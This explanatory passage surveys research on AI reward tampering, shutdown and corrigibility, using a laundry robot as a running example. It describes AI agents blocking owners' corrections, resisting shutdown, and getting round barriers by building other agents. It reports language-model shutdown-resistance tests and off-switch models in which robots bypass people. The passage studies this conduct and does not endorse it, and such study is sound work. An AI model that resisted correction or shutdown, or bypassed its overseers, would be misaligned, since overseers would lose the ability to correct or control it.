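The laundry robot doesn't compute a reward in a customer's home, so it would gain nothing by changing the reward formula. The danger is greater for a robot that keeps learning in the home, or one that chooses its actions by predicting its future reward. Everitt and colleagues say that current agents mostly can't tamper in serious ways.

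A secure chip might protect the formula from tampering, but it can't stop a robot with hands from covering a camera. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

### Judging the future by the present reward

Write S_t for the state of the world at time t and Θ_t for the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent maximises the expected sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it can gain by changing Θ. Everitt and colleagues build on a remedy from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent planning at time k maximises the expected sum of

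R(S_t; Θ_k).

The robot judges every future state by the scoring formula it has when it plans. If it considers rewriting the formula to award a million points for standing still, its current formula gives that future no points, so the rewrite would waste time.

The drawback appears when the current formula is wrong. Suppose a laundry robot's reward formula mistakenly gives it one point for each shirt it folds with the collar down. It has 100 shirts to fold, and after the tenth its owner will correct the formula to favour collars facing up. The robot could block the correction, but this would take as long as folding five shirts.

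- If the robot expects the correction to change its later behaviour, it predicts 10 points from allowing the correction and 95 from blocking it. It blocks the correction.
- If it plans as though it would fold collars down whatever happened, it predicts 100 points from allowing the correction and 95 from blocking it. It allows the correction and then folds the remaining 90 shirts properly.

Everitt and colleagues compare such designs in a small grid world, where the agent's task is to push diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. Passing the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain tiles.

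| Design | Best plan in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Uses the present reward and expects its behaviour to change with the settings | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present reward and ignores the effect of later changes | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
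| Tries to learn the reward the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

They say the choice between the two middle designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The design in the last row accepts correction because it treats the user's input as evidence about what to do. But it might ignore a correction it judges uninformative, or seek information by undesirable means such as forcefully interrogating the user.

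One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. A robot that has put a picture over its lens can still remember that the shirt is crumpled. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which would be difficult with a network of five billion parameters.

These results concern agents that maximise the objective their designers wrote. Nobody can yet confirm that a trained network does this, as attempts to inspect learned goals have shown. The results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

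### Why an agent might protect its goals

Steve Omohundro, who later proposed provable contracts together with Max Tegmark, gave the general argument for goal preservation in a 2008 conference paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless something explicitly counteracts them.

An agent chooses actions according to how well their predicted results serve its present goals. Changing those goals would change everything it does afterwards, so almost any change would lead to a worse future as judged by the goals it has now. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent such changes, which is why the laundry robot blocks its owner's correction.

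Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies a similar argument to survival. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to value its own existence. He also expects a capable agent to treat barriers around its software as problems to solve. For example, if its designers made it averse to editing its own code, it might build another agent to do the work.

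He allows exceptions. An agent might value having a particular utility function, save memory by deleting parts of its goals that it expects never to need, or deter an attacker by committing to retaliate even to its own detriment. In the last case, the change has to be visible to others, and Everitt and colleagues assume that this situation does not arise.

The argument applies only to the extent that a robot models the consequences of changes to itself. A policy that predicts the next few arm movements from camera images may never do this. A language model that plans an afternoon's housework could, because being switched off at three would affect the plan.

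### The off-switch game

A robot may have less reason to resist shutdown if it is unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot whose aim is to produce value for a person but which doesn't know how much a proposed action is worth to them. It can

- act at once and bypass the person;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
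- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a robot is about to throw away a stack of papers. With probability 0.8 they are rubbish and clearing them is worth +10. With probability 0.2 they include something important and the loss is −20. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the person always judges correctly, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

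0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. They allow only 60% of the good actions and let through 40% of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

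0.8 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × (−20) = 3.2.

This is less than 4, so the robot prefers to act. In this example, it defers only if the person errs less than a third of the time. The limit becomes stricter as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

A robot that is certain an action is good will lose something by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot relies on its own estimates of how likely the action is to be good and how likely the person is to be wrong. If a flawed reward model makes it 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, it will bypass an owner who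 errs only 5% of the time, even when the owner is right. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err less often when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring on serious matters.

A designer could make the robot less confident, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a household robot does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are not fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but the paper doesn't prove that uncertainty is enough.

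The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. The robot in the example could learn this by reading the papers.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may be worth bypassing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side information that the other lacks. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

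| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best policy is to allow the code only on a version 2 computer, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs version 1 code immediately and asks only about version 2 code, the person allows the version 2 code only on a version 2 computer, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore bypasses the person half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

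A household robot will often know things its owner doesn't, such as what happened in the kitchen while the owner was upstairs. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. But in some games, giving the person somewhat more information, or the robot somewhat less, makes the robot defer less often. Their game, like the original, has only one round and assumes that asking the person has no downside.

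### Evidence from shutdown tests

In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent shutdown. In simulation, it still did so occasionally when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports similar behaviour in several language models without robot bodies. The behaviour differed greatly between models and also depended on the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction to allow shutdown.

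Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for the tests without robots. The models had a task to finish and an instruction to allow shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, even when they told it a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied in every run. BlueDot published a one-week replication in which clearer instructions reduced one model's resistance from about 15% of runs to none in 100.

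The Google DeepMind researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. They also found signs that Gemini suspected it was being tested. They regard the results as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

One commenter on the post replied that this doesn't remove the original concern. In Omohundro's argument, an agent resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, so it needs no separate wish to survive. A model that resists in order to finish maths problems fits that description. Clear instructions may outweigh this reasoning without removing it. The two explanations are compatible, and the practical risk to a robot's owner is much the same under either, because household instructions rarely state what takes priority.

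All of this is weak evidence about household robots. The models in the Google DeepMind tests date from 2025, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) warns that fixed test scenarios can leak into training data, so a later model may pass because it was trained on the test. It proposes adding shutdown requests at different points in recordings of ordinary tasks. A developer could do the same with recordings of housework, as long as the requests went to the robot's planner and not just to a chatbot.

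### What corrigibility requires

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent should

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not stop people from pressing it;
3. not press the button itself or cause others to press it;
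4. make sure that any agents it creates also respect shutdown;
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Some researchers want a weaker requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. It also applies the requirement only in specified circumstances. For a household robot, the exceptions might include a toddler pressing the button while the robot is supporting someone on the stairs.

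According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems showing that agents which meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. Patience and the ability to discriminate between options make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button. *The Law of Stop* concludes that no mechanism inside the agent can guarantee that it stops, and that regulators should require external safeguards that work without its cooperation. The theorems don't quite prove the first conclusion, since a designer could build an agent that doesn't meet their conditions. An external safeguard is still sensible for a robot. One example is a switch that cuts power to the motors without going through the software, although a humanoid robot would fall over when the power was cut.

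### Five objectives in order

Nayebi proposes a design that gives the agent five objectives instead of a single task reward. In order of priority, they are:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid actions with large or irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the agent maximises the weighted total. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing a safety objective. Suppose the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. On the first objective, the agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, a weighted difference of 200 points. By acting, it could gain at most 120 points on truthfulness, 50 on low impact and 20 on the task. That total of 190 is 10 points less than it would lose, so the agent waits.

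For a single decision, the probability of a safety failure is guaranteed to be at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in learning the objectives and in planning, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. With these weights, and if every irreversible step scores −0.5 or worse on the fourth objective, the margins are 10, 50 and 5, so C is 0.32. To guarantee a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per decision, ε has to stay below about 0.003 points, on a scale where the totals span 470 points. Wider gaps between the weights help only partly, because errors in a heavily weighted objective also count for more.

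The guarantee for longer tasks is much harder to apply. It reduces the value of later rewards by a factor γ per step, and it requires every safety margin to exceed

2B_max × γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted value of the task. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, while B_max is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ gives a reward one step away less than a ninth of the value of an immediate one. A laundry robot that takes 1,000 steps to fold a shirt has to look much further ahead.

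Waiting for approval of each command is also impractical when a robot issues 20 movement commands per second. An owner could approve whole tasks instead, but would then be approving movements nobody had seen. Nayebi lists robot control as an open problem because continuous movements make it harder to measure an action's impact.

The design doesn't guarantee that the robot is useful or harmless, either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on balance. To show that his design benefits people in the single-decision case, he assumes that the overseer always switches the agent off when the available evidence suggests its action would do more harm than good. Like the off-switch game, this result depends on a person who pays attention and judges well.

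### Checking a robot that someone has altered

An attacker might overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, so like the other undecidability results, it rules out only a test that works in every case. Engineers could still detect an alteration by checking the software's fingerprint, then restore the approved version.

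Nayebi also argues that if the verifier checks only a fixed number of steps, a randomised procedure can decide efficiently whether the agent will misbehave within them. The manufacturer could prove the result while revealing only "safe" or "unsafe", so its network and its customers' records could stay private.

For a robot issuing 20 commands per second, a check of 5,000 steps covers just over four minutes. The verifier would also need a description of both the robot and the home, since the result applies to an agent and its environment together. The proposition defines safety as a zero probability of misbehaving, which seems too strict for a quick randomised check to establish. A robot that misbehaved only when a random number between one and a billion was seven would look safe in almost any sample.

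### Fixed rules and correctable rules

Some designers would prefer rules that nobody can change. With such rules, the robot has no update channel to exploit, a persuasive user can't get the rules changed, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure can't weaken them later. This is attractive for a few simple limits, such as a maximum contact force.

But nobody can correct a mistake in a permanent rule. A robot that must always stay 50 cm from people can never help someone who has fallen. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of rules grows. If each of 100 rules has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one rule contains a serious mistake is about 63%.

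Sermanet and colleagues, who created the ASIMOV benchmark, favour modifiable rules and don't advocate a universal constitution, because rules have to suit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. They consider rules generated from data and written in ordinary language an ideal way to govern a robot's behaviour, because people can read and modify them. This is a reason to let people change the rules, but a manufacturer still has to prevent the robot, or someone who has deceived it, from changing them.

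Another approach is to fix only the procedure for change. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts do this when they specify how people may vote to amend a rule. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, builds the procedure into the agent as a safety layer that lets authorised people change its goals and constraints, and counteracts its incentive to resist. The agent also acquires an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, so the tendency that Omohundro warned about helps keep correction possible. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces. He notes that strong enough hostile forces could break it, and leaves open how an agent should behave after a successful attack.

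Premise 5 must therefore allow authorised correction, and the procedure could differ between rules. For example, an owner might be allowed to forbid the robot from entering a room without anyone else's approval, while raising a force limit would need the agreement of the manufacturer and an independent inspector.

A fixed procedure for authorising changes can also be mistaken. If only the manufacturer can authorise changes and the company goes bankrupt, a robot that protects the procedure will refuse everyone else's corrections, including good ones. The designer has to decide in advance who inherits the authority, and write that into the part of the robot that is hard to change.
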